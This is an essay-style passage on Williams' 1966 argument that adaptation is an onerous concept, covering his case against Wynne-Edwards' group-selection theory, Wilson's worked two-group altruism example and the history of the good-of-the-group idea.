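# Williams' parsimony argument against group selection, and the rule that adaptation is an onerous concept

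## Adaptation, side effects and selection between groups

In 1966 the American biologist George C. Williams published *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, a book about when biologists are justified in saying that a feature of an organism is there for a purpose. Williams called adaptation an onerous concept, meaning that anyone who claims one bears the burden of proof and should make the claim only when the evidence requires it. He added that even then, biologists should attribute the adaptation to no higher a level of organization than the evidence requires. If a behaviour's usefulness to individual animals explains it, biologists should not also explain it by its usefulness to the flock or the species.

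Williams' main target was the idea that animals restrain their breeding for the good of their group, which the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards had defended four years earlier. Biologists have since tested that idea in models, in the field and in the laboratory. Philosophers have asked whether parsimony, the preference for hypotheses with fewer causes, entities or processes, is a reason to believe anything about nature. A similar rule for artificial intelligence would ascribe goals only to the simplest or smallest mechanism that explains a system's behaviour.

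### Natural selection and fitness

Suppose the zebras in a population differ in running speed. Faster zebras escape predators more often, so on average they leave more offspring, and their offspring tend to be fast as well. Over the generations, the average speed goes up. This example, from Okasha's *The Units and Levels of Selection*, has everything natural selection requires: individuals that vary, variants that leave different numbers of offspring, and offspring that resemble their parents.

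A zebra's fitness is its expected number of offspring, which depends on its chance of surviving to breed and on how well it breeds if it survives. Because fitness is an expectation, a fast zebra killed by lightning in its first year was still fitter than its slow neighbours. Offspring resemble their parents largely because they inherit their parents' genes. Many genes come in more than one version, called alleles. If one allele makes zebras slightly faster than another does, selection for speed makes that allele more common in the population.

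Selection depends on relative success. If a population is already as large as its food supply allows, and a mutant lays twice as many eggs as the others, the mutant's descendants take over but the population ends up the same size as before. Selection can even harm the whole population. If some organisms pollute their surroundings in a way that hurts them all but hurts non-polluters more, the polluters will spread while the population declines.

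### Adaptations and lucky side effects

A trait is an adaptation for some effect if it evolved because selection favoured it for that effect. That effect is the trait's function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but ancestral animals with hearts did better because of the pumping. The noise is a side effect, so the heart is an adaptation only for pumping.

Some side effects are useful, so they can be mistaken for adaptations. Williams' plainest example is the flying fish, which would die if it did not fall back into the water after a glide. Falling back is still not an adaptation, because anything with mass comes down. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson point out in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* that fish with mass never competed against weightless fish. The return to the water is a fortuitous benefit, meaning a useful effect that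 played no part in why the trait evolved. Sober and Wilson reject Williams' case against group selection, but they regard the distinction between adaptations and fortuitous benefits as common ground.

Another of Williams' examples bears more directly on the dispute over group selection. Earthworms improve the soil as they feed. The worm's gut is an adaptation for extracting nutrition for the worm, and the benefit to the soil and everything that grows in it is a side effect. So an adaptation can benefit something larger than the organism without being an adaptation *for* providing that benefit.

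Whether a trait is an adaptation depends on its history, not on whether it is advantageous now. A trait can therefore be useful without being an adaptation for that use. Sea turtles dig their nests with their forelegs, but turtles had forelegs long before any turtle came ashore to nest. An adaptation can also stop being advantageous. Wings that evolved for flight would remain adaptations for flight even if a new predator that hunts in the air made flying a liability.

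The skull bones of a newborn mammal have not yet fused, and the open joints between them ease its passage through the birth canal. Darwin noted in 1859 that young birds and reptiles have the same joints, though they need only break out of an egg. He inferred that the joints arose from general laws of growth and that mammals later took advantage of them. In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) used his example to show that biologists had conflated two definitions of adaptation. The joints are not an adaptation for birth under Williams' definition, but they are an important one under that of the biologist Walter Bock, who counted any feature that now helps its owner survive and reproduce. Gould and Vrba adopted Williams' definition and proposed "exaptation" for useful features that selection did not build for their present use.

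Some of Gould and Vrba's colleagues preferred Bock's usage because we can observe what a feature does today, but its history is hard to recover and sometimes lost. This complaint is fair, and it applies to the whole subject. Gould and Vrba replied that recovering history is difficult but possible. For example, they said, a small running dinosaur with feathers, ancestral to birds, would show that feathers did not first evolve for flight.

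Williams required an adaptation to show signs of good design as well as a history of selection, and he had tests for good design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* cites his treatment of an experiment by the embryologist C. H. Waddington, who bred fruit flies for an abnormal thorax until the abnormality became common. Although selection had produced the trait, Williams refused to call it an adaptation because he saw it only as a disruption of development.

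### Individuals, groups and altruism

Natural selection requires only variation, unequal reproduction and inheritance, so in principle it can act on anything that multiplies, including groups. Individual selection arises from fitness differences between individuals within a group, while group selection arises from differences in survival or output between groups. Both can act on the same trait at the same time, and they need not conflict, since some behaviour helps both the animal that performs it and its neighbours.

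A trait that benefits groups may have evolved without group selection. A herd of fast zebras is less likely to die out than a herd of slow ones, but if speed spread because fast zebras outlived slow ones, the herd's security is a fortuitous benefit. Sober and Wilson argue that a set of animals forms a group with respect to a trait only if its members' versions of the trait affect one another's fitness. A zebra's fitness here depends on its own speed and not on its neighbours', so the herds are not groups in this sense. Without this condition, the definition of group selection would cover herds that happened to be uniformly fast or uniformly slow, because all the differences in fitness would lie between herds.

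Selection between groups favours altruism, while selection within groups opposes it. In biology, altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness relative to others in its group and raises the fitness of the group. The definition does not involve motives, so an insect or even a virus can be an altruist, and "selfish" describes individuals that do not behave this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys. A monkey that calls out when it sees a predator warns the others but draws attention to itself. One that keeps quiet benefits from its neighbours' calls and runs less risk.

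Within any one group, then, altruists become less common. Even a group of only altruists is vulnerable, because a single selfish mutant receives help without giving any, and its descendants multiply. Richard Dawkins later named this "subversion from within". If individual selection were the only kind, help that reduces the helper's own fitness should disappear, so altruism is a much better test for group selection than traits that benefit everybody.

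### A worked example with two groups

Wilson (1989), in *Levels of Selection*, uses a small calculation to show how altruism can nevertheless spread. Each individual has a baseline fitness of 10 offspring. An altruist gives up 1 offspring and provides a randomly chosen group-mate with 5 extra. Individuals reproduce asexually, and offspring are the same type as their parent.

In a group of 100 with 20 altruists, each altruist can help any of the other 99 members. An altruist loses 1 unit of fitness by helping and can receive help from the 19 other altruists, while a selfish individual loses nothing and can receive help from all 20.

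- Altruist: 10 − 1 + (19 × 5)/99 = 9.96 offspring
- Selfish: 10 + (20 × 5)/99 = 11.01 offspring

A second group of 100 has 80 altruists, and everyone in it does better.

- Altruist: 10 − 1 + (79 × 5)/99 = 12.99 offspring
- Selfish: 10 + (80 × 5)/99 = 14.04 offspring

In both groups, an altruist has about 1.05 fewer offspring than a non-altruist, but the groups differ in size after reproduction. The first produces 20 × 9.96 + 80 × 11.01 = 1,080 offspring, and the second produces 80 × 12.99 + 20 × 14.04 = 1,320 (using unrounded figures). About 199 of the first group's offspring are altruists, as are about 1,039 of the second's. Altruists therefore make up 1,238 of the 2,400 offspring, or 51.6%.

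| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists among parents | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per selfish individual | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists among offspring | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

Altruists have declined in each group but increased overall, because they tend to live with other altruists. On average, an altruist has 67 altruistic group-mates and a selfish individual has 32. The altruist therefore gains about 1.77 more offspring from others' help than the selfish individual does, which is more than the 1 it gives up by helping. Statisticians call this kind of reversal between the parts and the whole Simpson's paradox.

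Wilson notes that this gain, found by adding the two groups together, is biologically meaningful only if their members mix when they disperse or compete to found new groups. If they do neither, and food shortage cuts each group back to 100, the first group has about 18 altruists and the second about 79. Altruists then make up 48.6% of the total, so their overall share has fallen. Even if both groups could grow without limit, so that the second came to outnumber the first, selfish individuals would keep replacing altruists inside each group until no altruists remained. Altruism can keep spreading only if the altruistic group's additional offspring help form new groups before that happens.

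The new groups must also differ again in their share of altruists. If the pooled offspring formed groups with identical shares, the result would be the same as in a single population, where by Wilson's figures altruists fall from 50% to 47.8% in one generation. Chance alone would almost never divide 200 individuals into one group with 20 altruists and another with 80. Something has to bring altruists together, and the most familiar candidate is relatives staying near one another.

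Whether the example shows group selection at all is disputed. Sober and Wilson used the same numbers in a 1998 book, and Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, objected that no figure for "group fitness" enters the calculation. Each group's output is just the sum of what its members produce. On his account, an allele for altruism helps copies of itself to reproduce when its carrier is among altruists, but mostly helps rival alleles when its carrier is among selfish individuals.

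He is right about the arithmetic. Averaging each type over both groups, as in the last column of the table, predicts the outcome correctly. Wilson had already granted this in 1989, but he objected to calling the result individual selection. The type with the higher overall average is by definition the type that spreads, so on that usage everything that evolves would evolve by individual selection, and the claim that individual selection explains nearly all adaptations could never be false. Williams meant it as a claim that could be false. He accepted that group selection might in principle produce altruism but doubted that it often had, and this doubt makes sense only if individual selection means selection within groups.

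### Two questions about group selection

Group selection can also act without producing a group adaptation. If the two groups instead start with 45 and 55 altruists, and nothing else changes, the group with more altruists still produces more offspring, 1,220 against 1,180, so there is still selection between groups. But the altruists' overall share now falls, from 50% to 47.9%. If the decline continued until everyone was selfish, group selection would have acted along the way, but selfishness would have evolved despite its effect on groups. It would be absurd to call it a group adaptation, as Sober and Wilson say of such a case.

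A group adaptation is a trait that evolved because it helped groups. Sober and Wilson use the name "Williams' principle" for the claim that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. This claim is about what causes adaptations, whereas Williams' rule is about which level a biologist should believe in on given evidence. The converse of the principle does not hold, because selection at a level may produce no adaptation there.

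The dispute over group selection therefore involves two questions. The first is whether selection between groups occurs in nature, meaning that groups differ in survival or output in ways that affect which traits spread. The second is whether this selection has produced any traits that exist because of what they did for groups.

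## Wynne-Edwards and the good of the group before 1966

Before 1960, few biologists thought of individual selection and group selection as rivals. Sober (2009), in *Darwin y la selección de grupo*, describes them as two tools in the same box. Darwin had used both. From the 1930s on, biologists used whichever seemed more intuitive for the trait at hand, and only a few brief sceptical remarks about selection between groups appeared in print.

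### Darwin and the nineteenth century

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin asked how courage and loyalty could have evolved. Men ready to die for their comrades would on average leave fewer children than men who hung back, so selection within a tribe seemed unable to spread these virtues. But a tribe with many such men would defeat most other tribes, and Darwin wrote that this would also be natural selection. He had no calculation showing which effect would prevail.

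Darwin reasoned in a similar way about social insects. A honeybee that stings a mammal often cannot withdraw its barbed sting, and dies. Darwin thought such a sting could still evolve if stinging helped the colony. Worker ants and bees that never breed posed a harder problem, which he again explained by their usefulness to the community. Sober counts all three cases as group selection. Darwin refused to use group selection to explain a fourth case, the sterility of hybrids such as mules. Sterile hybrids may help to keep species distinct, but he did not assume that the sterility evolved for that reason. No parent gains by having barren offspring, and he concluded that the sterility was a by-product of other differences between the species.

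Other scholars, including the philosopher Michael Ruse, read Darwin as a firm individualist who wavered only about human beings. Sober, who belongs to one of the two camps, warns that both want to claim Darwin as a forerunner. Whether the insect cases count as group selection depends partly on definitions, because Darwin spoke of selection acting on the family, and a hive is a family.

In his history of group selection, reviewed in Political Descent's *Evolutionary Restraints* (2011), Mark Borrello finds the same readiness to accept group selection in almost every important biologist of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The Portuguese man-of-war looks like a single jellyfish but is a colony of joined animals, and biologists who argued over whether to call it one individual or many had little reason to insist that selection acts only on individuals. The Russian zoologist and anarchist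 Peter Kropotkin had a different reason for accepting group selection. In the sparsely populated Siberian steppe, he saw animals struggling much more against the climate than against one another.

### Chicago and the population as an organism

The most systematic version of these ideas came from the University of Chicago. Blomquist (2007) describes the views of its two leading animal ecologists in *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole*. Warder Clyde Allee spent much of his career gathering evidence that animals benefit from living in groups, and he believed this benefit was ancient enough to underlie all animal life. Alfred Emerson studied termites, which live in colonies with an elaborate division of labour, and extended what he saw there to whole populations and even to communities of many species. He thought feedback among the members moved each of these "superorganisms"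 towards homeostasis, a steady state maintained by correcting departures from it, as a mammal's body keeps its temperature constant.

Allee, Emerson and three co-authors published a large textbook, *Principles of Animal Ecology*, in 1949. In its section on evolution, Emerson argued that integrated populations "would not exist as entities unless selection acted upon each whole system". This is close to Williams' principle. Emerson treated it as an observed fact that populations are adapted wholes, and inferred that selection must have acted on them. The observation is the weak point, because a population can be orderly and stable as a result of what its members do for themselves. The order is then a fortuitous benefit, and is not evidence of selection between populations.

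Allee and Emerson pointed to their colleague Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics, for theoretical support. In 1945 Wright had sketched a model in which a trait that harms its bearers but helps their group spreads because groups with the trait survive better. Blomquist finds that the two ecologists cared little about the model's details and used it to justify looking for selection above the level of the individual.

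LaMont Cole, who took his doctorate at Chicago in 1944, went on believing in integrated populations despite the findings of his own thesis. He had counted the small animals living under boards in an Illinois wood to learn whether they formed an integrated community, and found that they shared only a tolerance for the same temperature, damp and darkness. He treated this as one exception, and in 1950 he called the textbook's case for selection on units larger than the individual "convincing, even uncontestable".

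In his later work, Cole often reasoned from the good of the species. He suggested that mammary glands exist to integrate parent and offspring, and that fish lay more eggs than can survive because the surplus young are food for the rest. In an influential paper of 1954, he argued that a species that spends too much energy on needless reproduction will lose out in competition with other species. But he did not explain how reproductive restraint would spread within a species whose more fertile members leave more young. Much of what biologists then wrote about behaviour had the same gap, including the idea that pecking orders exist to spare the flock wasteful fights.

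### From fulmars to a general theory

Vero Copner Wynne-Edwards (1906–1997) tried to fill that gap. He had studied at Oxford under Charles Elton, who pioneered research on animal numbers, then taught in Montreal and from 1946 held the chair of natural history at Aberdeen. He spent much of his time in the field, working in the Canadian Arctic and logging the seabirds he saw on repeated crossings of the North Atlantic. These were harsh and thinly populated places, like those where Kropotkin had worked.

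Wynne-Edwards found his first evidence in the fulmar, a seabird that nests on cliffs. In 1939 he estimated that only a third to two-fifths of the birds in a breeding colony were rearing young. If selection favours animals that leave as many offspring as possible, it is hard to explain why so many adults were not. He proposed that fulmars had evolved to refrain from breeding because this kept the population from growing too large.

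Wynne-Edwards generalized the idea in the 1950s, against the view of the Oxford ornithologist David Lack that each pair of birds raises as many young as it can feed. In his encyclopedia entry *Wynne-Edwards, Vero Copner*, Borrello traces the theory to Wynne-Edwards's review of Lack's 1954 book on animal numbers. Lack treated the birth rate as given and supposed that deaths rise or fall to balance it. Wynne-Edwards replied that Lack had confused fecundity, the number of young produced, with fitness. He argued that a stock made up of the most fecund birds might destroy itself, so selection could just as easily favour a low birth rate, through the survival of populations that did not outgrow their resources.

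He had already applied this to seabirds at an ornithological congress in Basel in 1954. Seabirds feed on the open sea, where a pair can hardly defend a territory. But he argued that a species could limit the number and size of its colonies, and so have as many birds as possible without spoiling their feeding. He was in the United States when British ornithologists met to debate population ecology later in the decade, so his student George Dunnett read out his paper, in which Wynne-Edwards proposed that populations regulate themselves by social conventions.

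### How the mechanism was supposed to work

The full theory appeared in 1962 in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*, a book of some 650 pages that draws on decades of field observation and uses few statistics. It starts from the danger of overfishing, which fishermen know well. Suppose a stock of fish can reach 1,000 tonnes and grows fastest at half that size, when it adds 100 tonnes a year. A fleet that holds the stock at 500 tonnes can land 100 tonnes every year. If more boats join and fish the stock down to 200 tonnes, it adds only 64 tonnes a year on the standard (logistic) growth curve, so the larger fleet lands about a third less. Each new boat may still make money for its owner, because the whole fleet shares the loss.

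Wynne-Edwards argued that animals face the same danger with their own food. If they ate and bred until hunger stopped them, they would damage the supply before starvation reduced their numbers, leaving less to eat in later years. He concluded that competition for food cannot protect the supply, so something else must stop the population from growing while food is still plentiful.

Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals compete for substitutes for food, which he called conventional prizes. The main ones were territory and social rank. A bird that wins a territory gets a place to breed and enough food around it. The losers must leave or go without breeding, even though no bird is starving yet. If territories are large enough, or the privileges of rank scarce enough, this competition limits the population to a level the food supply can support. Wynne-Edwards thought that all social behaviour originated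 in this kind of competition, and he defined a society as a group of animals that compete for conventional prizes.

The animals need some measure of how crowded they are for the cap to follow changes in the food supply. Wynne-Edwards believed they get it from communal displays, which he named "epideictic" after a Greek word for presenting a sample. His examples included the dawn and evening choruses of territorial birds and the gatherings of birds at their roosts.

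His clearest example was the starling in winter. During the day, each bird feeds on its own familiar ground and learns how much food there is. At dusk it joins an enormous flock at the roost, and the excitement of the gathering gives it an impression of how many competitors it has. From these two impressions, it unconsciously judges whether the neighbourhood is overcrowded. If it is, some birds leave for other districts. Wynne-Edwards admitted that this picture was somewhat oversimplified.

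Wynne-Edwards thought that other displays adjusted breeding itself. In the sage grouse and the ruff, a wading bird, males gather on a display ground called a lek, where a few dominant males do most of the mating with the females that visit. He suggested that these males keep track of the matings and lose interest once they reach a suitable total, leaving any remaining hens unmated. He cited an observer who had seen sage grouse hens fly away unmated on busy mornings.

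The system is homeostatic. When food is plentiful relative to the number of animals, more of them hold territories and breed, and when it is scarce, fewer do. The idea explained why animals fight over space when they could be eating, why they gather in noisy crowds that attract predators, why healthy adults fail to breed, and why most populations neither explode nor vanish.

### Why selection between groups had to do the work

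An animal that does not limit its breeding raises extra young on food that its neighbours have left uneaten. Restraint is therefore altruism in the biological sense, and selection within the group should remove it.

In his first chapter, Wynne-Edwards wrote that biologists recognized selection between individuals and selection between species, but that neither could account for social conventions. He added a third kind, selection between groups of the same species, and said it was much more important than selection between individuals in everything to do with population numbers. Where the two conflict, he wrote, "group selection is bound to win, because the race will suffer and decline" and another race with stricter control of its members will take its place. He cited Wright and the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky in support.

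This argument requires groups to stay in one place, so that their members' descendants inherit the benefit of past restraint or the damage from past overuse. Wynne-Edwards had some evidence for this, since most starlings return to the same roost and the same feeding ground. He did not show that group selection must prevail. A population of unrestrained breeders may eventually ruin its food supply and die out, but unrestrained mutants or immigrants may take over restrained populations long before any group dies out. The outcome depends on how fast each process runs, and the book has no calculation of either.

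Even so, Wynne-Edwards, unlike Cole and Emerson, said which traits served the group, how they did so, how they disadvantaged the individual and what kind of selection had produced them. This gave critics much more to examine than a vague remark about the good of the species. They could ask whether starlings really respond to the size of a roost, or whether groups die out often enough for group selection to work. He had also explained most of social life by a single mechanism, so an objection to that mechanism threatened much of his theory.

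### The first readers

The book reached a wide audience. People were beginning to worry about human population growth, and some non-specialist commentators thought Wynne-Edwards had confirmed that overcrowding caused many kinds of modern social problems. In August 1964 he explained the theory to general readers in *Population Control in Animals*, a Scientific American article whose introduction contrasted man with the many animals that keep their numbers fairly constant.

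Professional biologists were less enthusiastic. Elton, Wynne-Edwards's old teacher, found the book dogmatic and complained of "woolly thinking", and Lack was harsher. According to Political Descent, however, Borrello concludes that Lack had no better evidence for his own theory and relied mainly on parsimony and on an audience already inclined to think in terms of individuals.

In *The Functions of Communal Displays*, the Danish zoologist Braestrup (1963) argued that a starling might be able to sense whether its roost holds 160,000 birds or 200,000, but could not judge population density without also knowing how large an area the birds came from. A rise could mean crowding, or it could mean that birds had come from farther away. The brambling, a finch, was a worse problem for the theory. Its roosts can hold several million birds, but they change location from one invasion year to the next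 and even within a winter, so their size cannot show the population density of any fixed district.

Braestrup thought Wynne-Edwards's account of leks absurd, and reported that merely describing it had caused much merriment at a meeting of his natural history society. A hen that loses her eggs to a predator comes back to mate again, so an unusually large number of matings may mean either that there are many hens or that many nests have failed. The males never visit the nests and cannot tell which. The dominant males also tire and give way to others during the season, so none of them is there to count all the matings. The original observer had explained that the sage grouse hens left because it was late in the morning, and had seen other hens go elsewhere to mate.

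These objections are strong, but they concern only displays. Braestrup was certain that animals can regulate their own numbers, and thought territorial behaviour was a likelier way to do it than displays. He also accepted group selection, and proposed that communal displays help make it possible by binding animals into distinct groups. His general complaint was that Wynne-Edwards had collected facts that could fit his theory, when he should have looked for facts that could disprove it.

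Braestrup was no more cautious with his own example. Some male ruffs have whitish plumage, which makes the display ground easier to see but also exposes them to predators. Dominant males let these males into their territories without attacking them. Braestrup concluded that apparently only selection between groups could explain this tolerance. He did not consider whether a dominant male might himself benefit from the tolerance, for instance because a conspicuous companion attracts more females to his territory.

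## Williams' rule of 1966

Williams thought biologists often made the kind of leap that Braestrup made about the ruffs, and he proposed a rule to prevent it.

### The ground rule

Williams (1966), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, called his proposal a ground rule, then added that "doctrine" might be a better word. It has three parts:

- Biologists should use the concept of adaptation only where they really need it.
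- When they do need it, they should place the adaptation at the lowest level of organization that the evidence allows.
- In explaining it, they should assume that the simplest form of natural selection is enough, unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise. By the simplest form, Williams meant competition between alternative alleles in an interbreeding population.

The part of Williams' rule about levels of organization is the lowest-level rule. The presumption in favour of alleles concerns the process that produced a trait, not the unit that benefits from it. An allele for speed spreads by making faster zebras, so the speed is an adaptation of the zebra even though the competition was between alleles. Williams held that, with minor qualifications, this process can produce adaptations only for the genetic survival of individuals. A biologist who finds that this process is enough to explain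 a trait therefore has no reason to attribute the trait to selection at a higher level.

Williams' principle, the claim that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level, is not among the three parts, but he relied on it. Without it, a biologist could accept that only alleles within populations had competed and still say that a trait exists for the good of the population.

In Williams' view, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had settled the case for natural selection by 1932. Many later biologists claimed to accept their theory while describing adaptations that it could not produce. In the book's last chapter, *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, Williams blamed the lack of an agreed procedure for answering the question "What is its function?", which biologists answered largely by taste and intuition. He cited the ornithologist Dean Amadon, who wrote in 1959 that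 males can take risks in bird species where one male mates with several females because "males need not be as numerous as females". An individual male does not benefit from being expendable, so the remark makes sense only if the species has a collective interest, as a nation might. Williams suspected that some biologists also wanted to find a moral order in nature, and so welcomed signs that animals cared about more than themselves.

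### Why adaptation is onerous

Mechanics fully explains the path of a falling apple, just as it would the path of a falling rock. Explaining why the apple has waterproof wax on the outside and dormant embryos inside also requires referring to a long period of selection for effectiveness in propagating the tree. Williams wanted biologists to invoke selection in this way "only as a last resort", when physics, chemistry or ordinary cause and effect could not fully explain a feature.

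Adaptation is an onerous concept because a biologist who calls an effect a function claims that an animal's ancestors varied, that some variants left more offspring because they produced the effect, and that the resulting machinery is suited to producing it. A biologist can show that the animal benefits from the effect just by observing the benefit, but that observation does not establish any of these claims.

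Williams' example was a fox walking to a hen house after heavy snow. The first trip is hard work, but it leaves a furrow that makes later trips much easier. The saving in food and energy might decide whether the fox survives the winter. Everything about the fox's legs and feet makes sense as a design for running and walking. Supposing that they are also designed for clearing snow explains nothing more about them, so Williams did not consider the paws a mechanism for making paths. He did count as adaptations the fox's ability to perceive which route is familiar and clear, and its motivation to take the easiest one. These adaptations exploit the furrow, but the furrow itself is a fortuitous benefit.

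Williams reasoned similarly about a flying fish. Gravity explains why the fish comes down, but not why it takes so long. It stays up so long because of a gliding mechanism that only selection could have perfected. Williams used the fish to argue against a more serious idea, that genes mutate to keep a species able to evolve. No physical copying process is perfect, so genes will sometimes change whether or not the changes are useful.

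Williams reserved "function", "purpose", "goal" and "mechanism" for effects that he believed selection had favoured, and used "cause" and "effect" for everything else. Dispersal is a function of apples, while their contributions to Newton's inspiration and to the economy of Kalamazoo County are merely effects. By the same convention, a biologist may say that turtles come ashore in order to lay eggs, but not that lemmings run into the water in order to drown themselves.

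*Adaptation*, a chapter in a Cambridge companion edited by David Hull and Michael Ruse, raises a difficulty for Williams' rule. Richard Dawkins and the biologist John Maynard Smith both define adaptations roughly as the features that a believer in divine creation would once have taken as evidence of a designer. It is odd for a demanding scientific concept to rest on what other people would have mistakenly believed. The chapter argues that if no better definition existed, biologists should drop the concept.

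Sober and Wilson give a better definition, which defines an adaptation by its history of selection and treats the appearance of design only as evidence of that history. Williams could not use quite this definition, because he refused to count the abnormal thorax of Waddington's flies as an adaptation even though he knew that selection had produced it. For him, "adaptation" partly meant good design, so he needed a way to recognize good design.

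### How to recognize a function

Williams took his best illustration from the theologian William Paley, who was answering the suggestion that the eye merely happens to be suitable for seeing. Paley pointed out that the eye has a series of transparent lenses, although almost all the rest of the body is opaque. Behind the lenses is a black membrane, at exactly the distance where they bring light to a focus. A large nerve connects that membrane to the brain. Any one of these facts might be an accident, but vision depends on all of them. If each had an independent one in a hundred chance of arising by accident, all three would occur together one time in a million. Paley concluded that someone had designed the eye, whereas Williams attributed its structure to selection for effective vision.

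Williams' test for a function was whether a mechanism serves it with enough precision, economy and efficiency to rule out chance. Comparison with human tools often helps, as when an engineer recognizes a lens in the eye or a suspension bridge in a skeleton. But biologists can also suspect that an organ has a function before they know what it is. Most fishes have a lateral line, an elaborate organ that runs along each side of the body. People have no such sense and had built nothing comparable, and for a long time nobody could say convincingly what the organ did. Biologists kept working on it because they were convinced that it was too complex, and too constant among related fishes, to be an accident. They eventually found that it is a sense organ related to hearing.

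A quick look at what an animal does can also mislead. Observers mistook the enlarged fins of the flying gurnard for wings. A less obvious mistake is to infer the function of a response from whatever triggers it. Williams cited the biologist Colin Pittendrigh's work on wild fruit flies, which time some of their activities by the daily cycle of light. The function of this timing is to match the flies' activity to changes in humidity, which they can predict better from light than from humidity itself.

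This point applies to Wynne-Edwards's starlings. Even if Braestrup was wrong and starlings can judge how crowded a district is from the size of a roost, it does not follow that their response has the function of limiting the population. A bird might leave a crowded district because it will find more to eat elsewhere.

Allee and his co-workers found that marine flatworms placed in fresh water survive longer in a group than alone, partly because the first worms to die release calcium, which protects the others. Allee regarded results of this kind as evidence that cooperation is fundamental to animal life. By Williams' criteria, this benefit does not show that the protection is an adaptation, because a dead worm will leak its contents whether or not this helps other worms. To show that it is an adaptation, a biologist would need evidence of a mechanism for providing the protection. For example,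 living worms might secrete calcium only when the water turns fresh and in amounts suited to the danger, while related species that never encounter fresh water might lack the ability.

Williams admitted that these tests leave a lot to judgement, and he relied on informal arguments throughout the book. He considered using a formal system of criteria that Gerd Sommerhoff had published in 1950, but thought too few readers would know it. He hoped a new science of adaptation would develop agreed standards, and suggested calling it "teleonomy", a word he took from Pittendrigh. Until then, two careful biologists could disagree about how much coordination is too much for chance, and they could not use his rule to settle the matter.

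### Fleet deer and a fleet herd

A herd of fleet deer is also a fleet herd, in that it loses few members to bears, but its safety is only the sum of what each deer does for itself. Williams asked his readers to imagine a herd with an organized defence, in which deer with unusually keen senses serve as sentinels and the fastest act as decoys, luring bears away from the others. This herd could be safer than one in which every deer just runs, and its division of labour would justify calling the herd itself an adapted unit. Selection between alleles within the herd would not be enough to explain that division of labour, because a decoy takes risks that benefit its rivals.

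Williams distinguished statistical organization from functional organization, in which the parts work together towards some end, ultimately reproduction. He pointed out that a herd of buffalo has a precise average weight and distribution of ages, just as a pound of peanuts has a precise average size. Even if a population keeps such figures very steady, that is only statistical organization. By this standard, Emerson and his Chicago colleagues had shown only that populations are orderly.

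Williams applied the lowest-level rule to earthworms, even though their effect on soil is plainly good for the group. Over centuries, the worms' slight improvements to the soil add up to a large benefit for later worms and the plants they depend on. But nutrition already explains the worm's gut and feeding behaviour completely, so adding soil improvement as a second purpose would explain nothing more and would violate parsimony. Williams said that if worms had features that made no sense for nutrition but were just what a soil-improving system needed, biologists would have to accept that the worms were adapted for improving soil. The gut would then be part of the organization of a whole ecological community.

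Mice that huddle in the cold lose less heat than mice that sit apart. Williams attributed this to each mouse's effort to keep itself warm. A mouse that presses against its neighbours also warms them, and the warmer the huddle becomes, the more it attracts other mice. He compared this to a panic in a burning theatre. Each person rushes for the exit, which usually saves lives, but also adds to the alarm that makes others rush. The crowd then jams the doors, and more people die than if everyone had left calmly. Williams thought there was no more reason to say that groups of mice are designed to conserve heat than to say that crowds are designed to spread panic. Both cases involve the same kind of process, and people are tempted to see a purpose in the huddle only because the result is good.

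Williams accepted that some groups are functionally organized. In a family of nesting birds, the parents supply warmth and food while the young concentrate on growing, and honeybees in a hive divide their work even more elaborately. A swarm of moths around a lamp and a mass of mussels on a wooden post show no similar organization. He conceded that some groups might be organized in ways too subtle for an observer to notice, but said parsimony requires definite evidence before anyone believes in such organization. As evidence, he would accept either teamwork in producing an effect or a mechanism by which individuals sacrifice themselves for the group's benefit.

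### Organic and biotic adaptations

Williams distinguished organic adaptations, which promote an individual's genetic survival, from biotic (or group) adaptations, which promote the survival of a population or some larger group. Any population that persists must contain organisms able to survive and breed, so its persistence does not show that it has biotic adaptations. An insect population, for example, may be only "a population of adapted insects". To show that it is "an adapted population of insects", a biologist would have to find features that help the population survive and that organic adaptation cannot explain.

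To tell organic adaptations from biotic ones, Williams asked what a feature seems designed to maximize. If insects' reproductive organs and behaviour are organic adaptations, they should look like good ways for each insect to leave as many descendants as possible. If they are biotic adaptations, they should look like good ways to keep the population large, growing or stable. These designs may differ greatly. A stable population might need some healthy insects to refrain from breeding when numbers are high, as Wynne-Edwards thought fulmars did.

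Williams thought biologists overlooked a simpler way of seeing populations, as part of the environment to which individuals are adapted. Other members of the population are an animal's potential mates and competitors, and they affect its risk of death at each age and its chances of breeding. An animal can be finely adapted to these conditions without the population being adapted to anything. Williams explained animals' need for company in the same way. Allee had considered this need a basic characteristic of life, but Williams suggested that social species first became used to living among others and then evolved further traits that work properly only in company.

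Williams' definition of a group left out families. Relatives share genes, so an allele that makes an animal help its relatives may spread because the help goes largely to other carriers of the allele. Williams used this reasoning, which the biologist William Hamilton had worked out two years earlier, to treat a beehive as a product of ordinary selection between alleles. He therefore did not see the barbed sting and the sterile workers, which Sober counts among Darwin's cases of group selection, as counterexamples. Readers who classify a hive as a group will think he excluded the best evidence by definition. He would reply that competition between alleles in an interbreeding population is enough to explain the hive.

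Williams made a further exception for animals that can recognize one another and remember favours. An individual with many friends and few enemies will tend to do well, so selection can favour helping animals that are not relatives. Williams saw no limit in theory to how elaborate such help could become, and he thought this kind of selection had increased the human capacity for altruism and compassion. The help would still be an organic adaptation, because it would evolve only as far as the likely repayment made it worthwhile for the helper. Selection might produce parents who die for their offspring, but not animals that die for friends. He believed few species had the necessary mental abilities. Robert Trivers developed the idea in 1971 under the name "reciprocal altruism".

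### Parsimony, theory and the survey

It is easy to read the book as one long appeal to parsimony, but Williams had two other arguments, and they can fail separately.

The appeal to parsimony applies when a trait's usefulness to individuals already explains it, so a biologist has no need to suppose that groups were selected too. If this is good advice, it is good whether selection between groups was common or rare. Philosophers have since disputed whether parsimony is a reason to think that group selection did not happen.

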